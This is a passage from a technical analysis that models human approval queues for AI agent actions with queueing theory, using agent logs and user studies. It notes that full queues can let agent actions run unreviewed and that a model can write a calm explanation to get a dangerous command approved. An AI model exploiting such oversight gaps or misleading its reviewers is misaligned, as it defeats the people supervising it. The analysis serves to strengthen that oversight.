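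Actions sent in groups raise the ratio even in the shortest windows. Busy and quiet spells raise it mainly in windows of a minute or more, and a daily cycle raises it only in windows of many minutes or hours. Groups of four and the daily cycle have the same ratio over an hour, but the groups cause far more blocking. An analyst should therefore measure the ratio in windows of a few minutes, about the time the example's queue takes to fill or empty.

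The gap measure also ignores order. Shuffling the gaps in a log leaves $c_a^2$ unchanged, even if all the short gaps were originally in the same ten minutes. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem with the coefficient of variation of requests per second by adding a second measure based on the change in the count from each second to the next.

### What logs of agents show

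No published study appears to measure the time between approval requests. The closest evidence comes from logs of tool calls, only some of which need approval, and logs of the requests that agents send to their language models.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed log of tool calls. It collected session logs from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Claude Code and Codex save these logs by default. The logs contain 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls. A session consists of one or more user requests, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent works through each request in steps. Each step is one run of the language model plus any tool calls it makes.

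| Tool calls | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Per user request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Per session | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

Tool calls are spread very unevenly across user requests. Half of the requests led to two calls or fewer, and that half accounts for less than a tenth of all calls. Most steps make only one call, so a coding agent's bursts are mostly long sequences rather than actions sent at the same instant.

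These figures cover all tool calls, including file reads and other steps that nobody has to approve. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed approval. At that rate, an average user request would produce fewer than one approval request, and a user request at the 99th percentile would produce eight. Timings from Codex also suggest that people approved few of the calls. Among calls that can be compared in the log, 90% took at most 0.24 seconds longer than the tool itself ran, which is too short for a person to read and approve a command. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approval, human or automatic, explains some of the longer delays. The developers were recording their own use, so other workplaces may differ.

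Sessions also alternate between activity and inactivity. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 35,037 sessions from one day of a coding agent's commercial use. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or a tool. Most pauses, including waits for approval, lasted between one and ten minutes.

The way agents work together can change how bursty their requests are without changing the average rate. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the same kind of task 500 times under each of three arrangements and recorded the gaps between requests to the model. When agents took turns, the mean gap was 4.8 seconds and the median 4.5. When one agent made a proposal and the others reviewed it at the same time, the mean was 4.9 seconds but the median was 0.4 milliseconds.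 When all the agents exchanged messages, 38% of gaps were below 50 milliseconds. Their fitted curves give a $c_a^2$ of about 0.1 for agents taking turns, far more regular than a Poisson stream, and about 1.6 for the simultaneous reviewers. These results come from one small model on one machine, and the team left tool calls for later work.

Large services show bursts too. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a company that hosts AI models. For most models, the gaps between requests varied more than in a Poisson stream. Busy periods tended to follow busy periods, and traffic had daily and weekly cycles. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, so software must have sent them. On one popular model, many users became active in the same period. Nixon and colleagues suggest these may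 have been related accounts or coordinated applications, which would not be independent sources.

Zhang and colleagues found no pronounced daily cycle in 1.48 billion requests to another service, which has customers around the world. A reviewer who serves one office should expect requests to follow the working day more closely.

This evidence shows that agents produce both kinds of burst, but not how bursty approval requests are, because a filter may pass on all of a burst or only part of it.

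### Actions sent together

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that an agent harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, can have several approval requests open at once. Suppose agents submit actions in groups of four, and the groups arrive as a Poisson stream at 12 an hour. The average is still 48 actions an hour. Suppose also that the queue accepts as many actions from each group as it has room for.

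A group can carry the queue past several states at once. If β is the arrival rate of groups, the balance between upward and downward moves is

$$\mu\,p_{n+1} = \beta\,(p_n + p_{n-1} + p_{n-2} + p_{n-3}), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, 4$$

where any $p$ with a negative index is zero. With β/μ = 0.2, the relative weights of the six states are 1, 0.2, 0.24, 0.288, 0.346 and 0.215, which add up to 2.288. The queue is full for 0.215/2.288, or 9.4%, of the time. The reviewer is busy 56.3% of the time and completes 33.8 reviews an hour, so the queue blocks 14.2 of the 48 actions, or 29.6%.

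The share of time the queue is full now differs from the share of actions blocked because the PASTA property holds for the groups but not for the individual actions in them. The first action in a group arrives when the queue is still as it was before the group, while the other three arrive after earlier actions in the group have taken places.

| Position in the group | Blocked if the system already held | Share blocked |
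|---|---|---|
| First | 5 actions | 9.4% |
| Second | 4 or more | 24.5% |
| Third | 3 or more | 37.1% |
| Fourth | 2 or more | 47.6% |

If the software lets blocked actions run, nearly half of all fourth actions run without review. This is especially bad when the last action matters most, for example when an agent proposes to build, test, package and publish a program. Shuffling each group before it enters the queue would spread the risk evenly, but the reviewer would then see the steps out of order.

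Groups also increase the number of places needed to meet a blocking target. With 14 places, blocking is 0.9% under Poisson arrivals but 8.2% when actions arrive in groups of four. Getting blocking below 1% with these groups takes 36 places. If the four actions are useful only together and the software refuses any group that doesn't fit, the five-place queue blocks 38.8% of actions.

Groups of four are an extreme case for a single coding agent, since only about 1% of the steps in *TraceLab* made that many calls. If instead 85% of submissions were single actions, 12% pairs, 1.5% threes and 1.5% fours, the queue would block 12.0% of actions at 48 an hour, not much more than under Poisson arrivals. This mix is invented, but it fits the averages and percentiles per step. Systems in which a coordinating agent starts several others at once may be closer to the extreme case.

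### Busy and quiet spells

Actions that arrive one at a time can still overwhelm the queue if they all come in the same part of the day. Suppose agents submit 144 actions an hour for a third of the time and nothing for the rest, which is again 48 an hour on average. During a busy spell, the offered load is 2.4. If spells are long, the queue settles into the steady state for that load, in which the chance of a full queue is

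$$\frac{2.4^5}{1 + 2.4 + 2.4^2 + 2.4^3 + 2.4^4 + 2.4^5} = 58.6\%$$

All the actions arrive during busy spells, so the queue blocks 58.6% of them, although it is full for only 19.5% of the day. The reviewer is busy 33% of the time. A manager who saw only the last two figures would think the reviewer had plenty of spare capacity.

Shorter spells cause less blocking, because the queue can hold some of the actions from a busy spell and clear them in the quiet spell that follows. The table gives the mean lengths of busy and quiet spells, which are exponentially distributed.

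| Busy spell | Quiet spell | Blocked with K = 5 | Time full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 2 min | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 min | 10 min | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 min | 40 min | 52.0% | 18.2% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 56.2% | 19.1% |
| Very long | Very long | 58.6% | 19.5% |

Extra places in the queue help only if they can hold most of the backlog that builds up during a busy spell. Suppose busy spells last exactly an hour and quiet ones exactly two. With unlimited room, the backlog reaches about 84 actions by the end of each busy hour and then takes 84 minutes to clear. The reviewer gets to every action, but the average wait is about 42 minutes.

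### Models that allow for bursts

**Batch-arrival queues** extend the simple model to actions that arrive together, as in the groups of four. An analyst using one must know the arrival rate of the groups, the distribution of group sizes and what happens when only part of a group fits in the queue. The average group size is not enough, because large groups cause most of the blocking. The analyst must also decide how close together two actions must arrive to count as one group. Two seconds is a reasonable limit when reviews take a minute, since the reviewer will almost never finish a review in that time.

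**Markov-modulated arrivals** describe spells. The arrival rate switches between two or more levels, and the time spent at each level is exponentially distributed. The state includes the current level as well as the number of actions in the system, so a queue with five places and two levels has twelve states instead of six. The table of spells uses this model. A two-level model has four parameters, an arrival rate and an average duration for each level. Estimating the durations requires a long log, because an eight-hour day contains fewer than three cycles of one hour's activity and two hours' silence.

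Arrival statistics may also change before the analyst can use them. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day record of requests to Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, in which the variability of the gaps between requests changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. The paper keeps the Poisson assumption for its own controller because the average rate is the only arrival statistic that is easy to measure continuously. The controller updates this rate at regular intervals, so it follows the daily cycle but misses bursts within an interval. The paper acknowledges that its predicted waits are therefore too short, especially near full load.

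**Kingman's approximation**, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, needs much less information. For a single reviewer with an unlimited queue, the mean wait is roughly

$$W_q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\mu}$$

where $c_s^2$ is the squared coefficient of variation of review times. For Poisson arrivals and exponential reviews, both squared coefficients are 1 and the formula gives the exact answer, 4 minutes in the example. For five-minute busy spells, $c_a^2$ is 11.7 and the formula gives 25 minutes. The exact wait is 28.

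The approximation assumes that gaps are independent, but in the groups of four, three zero gaps always come before a long one. With $c_a^2 = 7$, the formula gives a wait of 16 minutes, compared with the exact figure of 11.5. Replacing $c_a^2$ with the variance-to-mean ratio of counts per time window, which is 4, gives 10 minutes. The ratio is safer to use when gaps depend on each other, provided that the windows are long enough to include whole bursts.

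Kingman's formula does not give a blocking probability, because it assumes a queue with unlimited space. It is most useful as a quick check on whether bursts matter. If it gives a wait several times as long as the Poisson model does, a five-place queue will probably block many more actions than the M/M/1/K formula predicts.

When no formula fits, an analyst can replay the log against a simulated reviewer, adding synthetic traffic if the log is too short. For example, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) tests model servers with groups of six related requests, separated by irregular gaps with a squared coefficient of variation of 2.25. Like the formulas, a replay treats arrival times as fixed, so it is unreliable for agents that pause until the reviewer answers.

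### Grouping related actions

Some bursts exist only because the software requests approval for each step separately. For example, asking a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). The software could instead present related actions as a single request.

The benefit depends on how long the reviewer takes to review the combined request. The table compares ways of handling the groups of four. In every row of the table, the list has five places, and a combined request takes up one of them. Review times for combined requests are exponentially distributed, with the averages shown.

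| How the four actions reach the reviewer | Blocked | Mean time until all four have an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four requests at once | 29.6% | 4.2 min, for the 52% of groups that fit whole |
| One combined request, 4-minute review | 8.9% | 10.3 min |
| One combined request, 2-minute review | 0.6% | 3.2 min |
| One combined request, 1-minute review | 0.03% | 1.2 min |

If the combined review takes four minutes, the reviewer has saved no time. Blocking falls only because five combined requests can hold twenty actions, and a list with twenty places for separate actions would block fewer (4.3%). Combining actions saves time when the reviewer can assess the group faster than the four commands separately, for example because they share a purpose that has to be understood only once. But a one-minute review leaves fifteen seconds for each action, and the queueing model can't show whether that is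 enough.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is at best weak evidence that people give larger decisions more thought. A user may reject a plan because they want a different design, which is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous command in it.

Combining actions into one request also means that rejecting a bad action can block good ones. If the reviewer would reject 3% of actions when reviewing them singly, and the actions are independent, 11.5% of groups of four contain at least one action the reviewer would reject. The reviewer must then refuse the whole group, including up to three good actions, unless the software allows a separate answer for each action. Separate answers bring back some of the work that grouping was meant to remove.

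*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a model can write a calm explanation for a dangerous command, and requires the software's own warning to appear before the agent's words. A dangerous command is easier to miss when one summary covers four commands. The software could exclude any command it flags as high-risk from the group and ask about it separately.

Grouping works only for actions that the agent can list in advance. An agent that chooses each command after reading the previous result can offer a plan but not the exact commands. Approving the plan helps only if something checks that later commands stay within it.

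### Pacing the agents

Pacing spreads out the same requests without combining them. In the simplest method, an agent submits the next action of a group only after getting an answer to the previous one. In the example, this cuts blocking from 29.6% to 8.9%, assuming an agent drops the whole group if the list is full when it submits the first action. An agent gets all four answers in 10.3 minutes on average, the same as for a combined request with a four-minute review. Each agent holds its remaining actions itself, so much of the waiting moves from the reviewer's list to the agents.

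Smoothing out long bursts delays actions far more. Suppose agents produce 144 actions during one hour and none during the next two, and the software releases them to the reviewer one every 75 seconds. Blocking falls from about 56% to 2.3%, which is lower than under Poisson arrivals because the gaps between actions are now regular. But the software holds each action for an hour on average before the reviewer can see it, and the last ones for two hours. That may suit a batch of routine file deletions, but it is useless for a developer waiting to continue. Some actions will also no longer make sense by the time they reach the reviewer.

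If the busy spells are predictable, it may be better to reschedule the reviewers than to delay the actions. Three reviewers who work only during the busy third of the day work the same number of hours in total as one who works throughout. If they shared the five places, the queue would block 12.4% of actions instead of 58.6%, without any being held back. This suits a daily cycle, or jobs that start at a known time. It doesn't help with unpredictable bursts, unless the extra reviewers can leave other work at a few minutes' notice.

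## Whether a reviewer's throughput is an exponential service rate

The reviewer in the example can complete 60 reviews an hour, but a log of the queue would record only 43.7. The logged figure is throughput, which is averaged over idle time as well, while the model needs the service rate μ, the rate when the reviewer is busy. The model also assumes that review times are exponentially distributed. Times for similar work, such as bank calls and back-office jobs, vary more than an exponential distribution predicts, and the extra variation lengthens waits and increases blocking even when the mean stays the same.

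### Recovering the service rate

Throughput depends on how much work arrives. The same reviewer with the same five places would log 23.9 reviews an hour if agents submitted 24 actions, and 59.0 if they submitted 120. To recover the service rate, divide throughput by the fraction of time the reviewer is busy:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{reviews per hour}}{\text{share of time busy}} = \frac{43.7}{0.729} = 60$$

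An analyst who doesn't divide throughput by the fraction of time the reviewer is busy makes a queue with spare capacity look overloaded. With the throughput of 43.7 an hour as the service rate and 48 arrivals an hour, the offered load is 1.10 and the M/M/1/K formula predicts 20.8% blocking, when the true figure is 8.9%.

Approval software usually records when a request arrived and when somebody answered it, but not when the reviewer started reading. If the reviewer starts on every request at once, the busy time is the time during which at least one request was open. This is not true of a reviewer who does other work between requests. Suppose the queue has unlimited room, and the reviewer turns to other work whenever it is empty and checks it again every ten minutes. At least one request is then open 97.5% of the time, including time when requests are waiting for the reviewer to look. Dividing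 the 48 reviews an hour by 0.975 gives a service rate of 49 an hour instead of 60.

A safer method is to use only reviews of requests that were already waiting when the reviewer answered the previous one. The gap between the two answers is then the review time. In the example, this method drops the three in ten accepted actions that arrive when the reviewer is free. The analyst must still remove gaps in which the reviewer left the desk with requests pending.

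### Meetings, nights and other absences

An absence can be approximated as slower reviewing. A reviewer who spends one hour of an eight-hour day in a meeting can complete 420 reviews instead of 480, or 52.5 an hour averaged over the day. With that service rate, the formula predicts that the five-place queue blocks 51 of the day's 384 actions.

The real number is about 76. Once the meeting starts, the list fills in about four minutes and stays full until the reviewer returns, so about 45 of the 48 actions that arrive in that hour are turned away. The formula misses this because it spreads the lost hour evenly over the day, as if the reviewer were always present but slightly slower.

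Longer lists help little. A list with 14 places still blocks about 37 actions during the meeting. An unlimited list blocks none, but the reviewer comes back to about 48 more actions than usual and can clear only 12 of them an hour while keeping up with new ones, which takes about four hours. Pausing the agents or naming a deputy would help more.

Queueing theorists model absences separately, by treating the reviewer as a server that takes "vacations". The model's inputs are the service rate while the reviewer is working, the lengths of the absences, and a rule for when they start. If the reviewer leaves only when the list is empty, the mean wait increases by the average time left in an absence at a random moment during it. Checking the list every ten minutes therefore adds five minutes to the example's four-minute wait with unlimited room. If the absences were exponentially distributed with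 a mean of ten minutes, they would add ten minutes, because an action is more likely to arrive during a long absence than a short one.

Agents often wait the whole time a reviewer is away. In tests for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, four of five harnesses let an approval request wait with no time limit. If a request arrives at 6 p.m. and the reviewer answers at 9 a.m. the next day, the log records a response time of fifteen hours, even if the review took ten seconds.

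### Gaps in coding sessions

The *TraceLab* logs of 43 developers show how absences can dominate an average. Zhu and colleagues measured the time from the last event in a session to the user's next message. The mean was 46.7 minutes, but the gaps were distributed very differently from an exponential with that mean.

| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gaps | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 hours |
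| Exponential with the same mean | 32 min | 108 min | 3.6 hours |

The observed mean is more than twice the 90th percentile. Given these percentiles, the longest tenth of the gaps must account for at least 80% of the total time. The 99th percentile is about as long as a night away from work.

These gaps don't measure approval time, because a user may spend them reading the agent's answer, thinking about what to ask next, typing, eating lunch or sleeping. Taking 46.7 minutes as the mean review time would give a service rate of 1.3 an hour, and the model would then predict that the example's queue blocks 97% of actions.

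Capping the longest absences does not make the gaps exponential. Zhu and colleagues also report totals with every gap capped at one hour, which cuts the average human time per session from 7.6 hours to 1.2. If the mean gap fell in the same proportion, it would be about seven minutes. An exponential distribution with that mean has a median of about five minutes, far above the observed median of 1.4 minutes.

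A few sessions left open for days can also move the mean by several minutes without changing the typical gap. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives the same median for its version of the data but a mean of 39.5 minutes.

One other possible trace of approval in the logs is the delay in Codex's tool calls that the tools' running time does not explain. This delay averaged 1.11 seconds across 253,391 calls, but it was at least ten seconds for about 2,500 of them (1%). Zhu and colleagues tentatively link the long delays to shell commands, which they think are more likely to need approval.

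The breakdown by tool only partly supports that idea. Shell commands account for 64 of the 78 hours of unexplained time, but they are also by far the most common call. The 99th percentile is higher for a tool that mainly sends input to a command already running (14.9 seconds) than for shell commands (8.6 seconds), although new commands would seem more likely to need approval. SyFI TraceLab describes the unexplained time as an upper bound on waiting around the call, not a direct measurement of approval. Even if approval explained all the long delays, the log could not separate the time spent reviewing from the time before the user noticed the request.

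### Timed approvals

Experiments give better evidence about the reviews themselves. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved |
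|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% |
| The exact action as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 38.6 s | 32.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% |

The service rate therefore depends partly on what the screen shows. Calculating it requires mean review times rather than medians, but suppose the means are in the same proportion. If the example's reviewer takes a minute with the log, the short description would cut the review to about 25 seconds and the share of actions blocked from 8.9% to 0.3%. The reviewer would also reject 45% of the unsafe actions they reviewed, instead of 67.5%. Even if the software let every blocked action run, a reviewer using the log would stop 62% of all unsafe actions, compared with 45% using the short description.

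Volunteers who used the fourth screen were about five seconds faster than those who used the log, and they approved fewer unsafe actions. This suggests that review can sometimes be made faster without making it less safe, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference in unsafe approvals could be chance.

The average time per decision also depends on the mix of actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put participants in charge of an assistant that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day. One group decided on all 18 and spent 142.1 seconds in total, or 7.9 seconds per action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and escalated ten, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. That group spent 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds per escalated action. It made 44% fewer decisions but spent only 16%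 less time. If the ten escalated actions took equally long in both groups, the first group spent less than three seconds on each of the other eight.

A reviewer's measured rate under manual approval is therefore a poor predictor of their speed once an automated check goes first, as it now does by default in many of Anthropic's products. Both experiments used invented tasks with no real consequences, so their absolute times may not apply to people at work. Neither experiment reports the spread of individual review times, which is also an input to the queueing formulas.

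A survey suggests that review times vary widely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. One person's review times would then mix quick clicks with proper reading.

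With such a mixture, unlike with an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining depends on how long a review has already lasted. Suppose four reviews in five are glances that average 15 seconds, the fifth is a close reading that averages four minutes, and the durations of each kind are exponentially distributed. The overall mean is one minute. Once a review has lasted a minute, it is very likely a close reading, and on average it has another 3.7 minutes to run. If review times followed a single exponential distribution with the same mean, the average time remaining would be one minute.

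### Calls, back-office jobs and code review

Call centres have timed human service for decades. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) covers a small Israeli bank's call centre throughout 1999, when about 450,000 callers asked to speak to a person. In November and December, calls lasted 201 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 248 and a median of 124. The squared coefficient of variation is therefore (248/201)², or 1.52, compared with 1 for an exponential distribution.

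The times closely followed a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms followed a bell curve. A lognormal time is very unlikely to be close to zero, while an exponential time is more likely to fall in the first second than in any later one. The lognormal is more plausible for careful reviews, because reading even a simple command takes a few seconds.

In the first ten months of the year, 7% of calls lasted less than ten seconds. The call centre's manager found that staff were hanging up on customers to get some rest. After the manager dealt with the problem, the share fell to 2% and the mean call length rose from 185 to 200 seconds. Brown and colleagues note that incentives rewarding short calls or a high number of calls often lead to this behaviour. A target for reviews per hour similarly encourages reviewers to approve actions instantly, which is harder to detect than hanging up on a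 customer.

Mean call length also changed during the day. For ordinary calls it peaked twice, at about the times when most customers rang. If review times followed the same pattern, multiplying a busy hour's arrivals by the whole day's mean review time would underestimate the load. A 10% rise in both arrivals and review times would raise the example's offered load from 0.8 to 0.97.

Back-office jobs are closer to approvals, because the worker deals with a case instead of a conversation. *Call center service times are lognormal* (2018) fits a lognormal distribution to more than 280,000 such jobs from one month. The spread of the logarithm is 1.2, labeled a variance in one place and a deviation in another. The squared coefficient of variation is 2.3 if 1.2 is the variance and 3.2 if it is the deviation, both well above the exponential's 1.

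The published times for code review, which seems the closest comparison, measure how long a change takes to get a response or be merged, not how long a reviewer spends on it. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) reports a median time to first response of four hours on one review platform and five on another. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports how long recent changes took to be merged in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The medians were 1.04 and 0.62 days, and the 90th percentiles were 16.8 and 14.3 days. Exponential distributions with the same medians would have 90th percentiles of 3.5 and 2.1 days.

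These figures measure the time from submission to response or merging. They include waiting for a reviewer, nights, weekends and the author's own revisions, so they correspond to the model's response time, not its service time. A team could use them with Little's law to predict how many changes are open at once, but not to work out how long anyone spent reading.

### What the shape of review times changes

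For a queue with unlimited room and Poisson arrivals, the effect of irregular reviews on the mean wait has an exact formula. An arriving action finds the reviewer busy with probability ρ. It must then wait for the rest of the current review, which lasts $R$ on average, and for a full review of each action ahead of it in the line. By Little's law, the line holds $\lambda W_q$ actions on average. Hence

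$$W_q = \rho R + \frac{\lambda W_q}{\mu} = \rho R + \rho W_q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_q = \frac{\rho R}{1-\rho}$$

The shape of the distribution enters only through $R$. If every review takes exactly a minute, an action that finds the reviewer busy has 30 seconds of the current review left on average. If half of the reviews take no time and half take two minutes, the mean review is still one minute, but any action that finds the reviewer busy has arrived during a two-minute review, with one minute left on average. In general,

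$$R = \frac{1+c_s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}$$

where $c_s^2$ is the squared coefficient of variation of review times. Putting this into the equation for the wait gives the **Pollaczek–Khinchine formula**:

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c_s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}$$

Kingman's approximation reduces to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula when arrivals are Poisson. The table applies that formula to the example and adds the results for queues of limited length. In the last row, 90% of reviews take 35.5 seconds on average and the other 10% take 4 minutes 40 seconds on average, with review times exponentially distributed within each group.

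| Review times, all with a mean of one minute | $c_s^2$ | Mean wait, unlimited room | Blocked, K = 5 | Mean wait, K = 5 | Blocked, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly one minute | 0 | 2 min | 3.5% | 1.2 min | 44.4% |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 min | 8.9% | 1.6 min | 44.4% |
| Mostly quick, sometimes long | 4 | 10 min | 16.6% | 1.8 min | 44.4% |

With unlimited room on the list, actions wait five times as long for the irregular reviewer as for the perfectly regular one. Limiting the list to five places nearly removes that difference in waiting time, but the irregular reviewer's list then blocks more actions. It fills during a long review and stays full, so the actions that would have waited longest never get in. A team that monitored only the waiting time would hardly notice that its reviewer had become less regular.

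When the system can hold only one action, the shape of the service-time distribution doesn't affect blocking, because the calculation uses only average times. The reviewer waits an average of 75 seconds for an action and then takes an average of 60 seconds to review it. They are therefore busy for 60 seconds in every 135, or 44.4% of the time, and the system blocks that share of arrivals.

Evidence from similar work suggests a moderate correction. If review times varied as much as the bank's call times, the example's wait with unlimited room would be 5 minutes instead of 4. If they varied as much as the back-office job times, it would be between 6.6 and 8.4 minutes. The exponential assumption therefore probably underestimates the wait for a reviewer who handles mixed requests, though it would overestimate the wait for one who follows a fixed checklist.

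Blocking in a queue with several places depends on the whole distribution of service times, not only on $c_s^2$. A team with a log of review times can simulate the queue with times drawn from the log instead of choosing a formula. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (2025) does this for a call centre whose service times were unlikely to be exponential.

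### When AI help brings work back

AI tools can make review times more irregular while shortening them on average. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo model a task for which AI produces a draft and a person spends a time $r$ checking it. With probability $p$ an error escapes the check, and the same team later spends a time averaging $\bar{R}$ on repairs. The mean human time for an assisted task is

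$$\tau_A = r + p\,\bar{R}$$

Most tasks take only the checking time, but a few take far longer. As before, $\tau_H$ is the mean time without AI help and $C$ the human time the team can supply per hour, so the offered load is $\rho_A = \lambda\tau_A/C$ with help and $\rho_H = \lambda\tau_H/C$ without it. Let $c_A^2$ and $c_H^2$ be the squared coefficients of variation with and without help. Applying the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to both ways of working shows that AI help shortens the mean wait only if

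$$\frac{1+c_A^2}{1+c_H^2} < \frac{\tau_H^2\,(1-\rho_A)}{\tau_A^2\,(1-\rho_H)}$$

The left-hand side measures how much more irregular the work has become. The right-hand side is how much added irregularity the time saving can offset. It grows as the team without AI help approaches full load, because near that point even a small saving in mean time greatly shortens the queue.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's worked case, a task takes one hour on average without AI help, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10. With help, checking takes half an hour and 15% of tasks come back, so the mean is 0.85 hours and the squared coefficient of variation is 1.25. When tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, the mean wait is 33 minutes without help and 42 minutes with it. At 0.9 an hour, it is about five hours without help and three with it. The waits are equal at 0.76 an hour. If all tasks are alike, using AI for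 only some of them is never the best choice, because the wait either rises or falls steadily as the assisted share grows.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The model also holds the checking time fixed, although a busy reviewer may check less. The same mechanism applies to an approval gate if the reviewer has to repair the damage from wrongly approved actions. Suppose an AI-written summary cuts the review in the example from one minute to exactly 30 seconds, and the list has unlimited room. Any repair counts as part of the same job, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

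| Review | Mean reviewer time per action | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| No summary, exponential review | 60 s | 4 min |
| Summary, 5% of actions need a 6-minute repair | 48 s | 2.6 min |
| Summary, 1% need a 30-minute repair | 48 s | 10.6 min |
| Summary, 2% need a 30-minute repair | 66 s | 63 min |

The second and third rows have the same mean, but the wait is four times as long when repairs are rare and large. A short trial could easily miss this difference. If 1% of 384 actions a day need repair, that is about four repairs, so an estimate of $c_A^2$ from a single day would depend heavily on those few cases.

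The last row fails a more basic test. AI help can rescue an overloaded queue only if checking and expected repairs together take less time than working without it:

$$r + p\,\bar{R} < \tau_H$$

Otherwise the help reduces the reviewer's capacity. If 2% of actions need a 30-minute repair, the reviewer can handle at most 54.5 actions an hour, compared with 60 without the summary.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI help appears to take less work than it does when customers, auditors or another team have to make the repairs. This is especially likely with approval gates, because the person who approves a command is often not the one who restores the database it deletes. If another team did all the repairs in the example, the reviewer's log would show 30-second reviews and a mean wait of ten seconds, whatever share of the actions went wrong.

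## Fatigue that slows the reviewer

The example assumes that the reviewer works at 60 reviews an hour all day. In practice, a long queue may make a reviewer hurry or lose track, but that effect ends when the queue shrinks. Hours of steady work may also tire reviewers, who then stay slow until they rest, however short the queue is. If the rate falls from 60 to 40 reviews an hour, the five-place queue can block more than twice as many actions.

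### Speed that depends on the list

The M/M/1/K model already keeps track of the number of actions in the system, so it is easy to give the reviewer a separate rate $\mu_n$ for each number $n$. The balance between neighbouring states becomes

$$\lambda\,p_{n-1} = \mu_n\,p_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_n = \frac{\lambda^n}{\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_n}\,p_0$$

Suppose the reviewer handles 60 actions an hour with one or two present but slows to 40 with three or more. The relative weights of the six states, from zero to five actions present, are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.768, 0.922 and 1.106, which add up to 5.236. The queue is full for 1.106/5.236 of the time, so it blocks 21.1% of actions instead of 8.9%. The weights fall up to two actions and rise from there, so a long queue tends to stay long.

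| Reviews an hour with 1 or 2 actions present | With 3 or more | Blocked, K = 5 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 4.3% | 1.1 min |
| 60 | 60 | 8.9% | 1.6 min |
| 60 | 40 | 21.1% | 2.8 min |
| 40 | 40 | 25.1% | 3.5 min |

Extra places in the queue do little to reduce blocking when the reviewer slows down under load. With 20 places, the queue still blocks 16.9% of actions, compared with 0.2% for a reviewer who keeps a steady pace. With unlimited room, the queue has no steady state, even though the reviewer can handle up to 60 actions an hour and only 48 arrive. Each time the queue reaches three actions, there is a one in six chance that it never drops back to two. If the day starts with an empty queue, this permanent backlog begins after about 70 minutes on average. A queue with only two places never gets long enough to slow the reviewer. It blocks 26.2% of actions, five percentage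 points more than a queue with five places, but the mean wait falls from 2.8 minutes to 27 seconds.

Using the reviewer's average speed doesn't make the M/M/1/K formula accurate. The reviewer who slows from 60 to 40 reviews per hour completes 46.8 per busy hour, and with that rate the formula gives 17.7% blocking instead of 21.1%. *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal, 2016) reports significant errors of this kind for teams with an unlimited queue, even with a well-chosen representative rate.

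### Speed that depends on past work

Fatigue needs a variable of its own, because a reviewer can be fresh with a full list at nine in the morning and tired with a short one at five. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, use a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that tracks how much the operator has worked recently:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{b(t)-x}{\tau}$$

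Here $b$ is 1 while the operator works and 0 while they rest, and τ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. During work, $x$ rises towards 1, covering 63% of the remaining distance in each period of length τ. During rest, it falls towards 0 at the same rate.

A task that starts when the operator is in state $x$ takes a time $S(x)$. Savla and Frazzoli assume that S is continuous and convex, which allows a U shape: slow when the operator has done almost nothing, fastest somewhere in the middle, and slow again after long work. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use a curve from their earlier work on people supervising vehicles:

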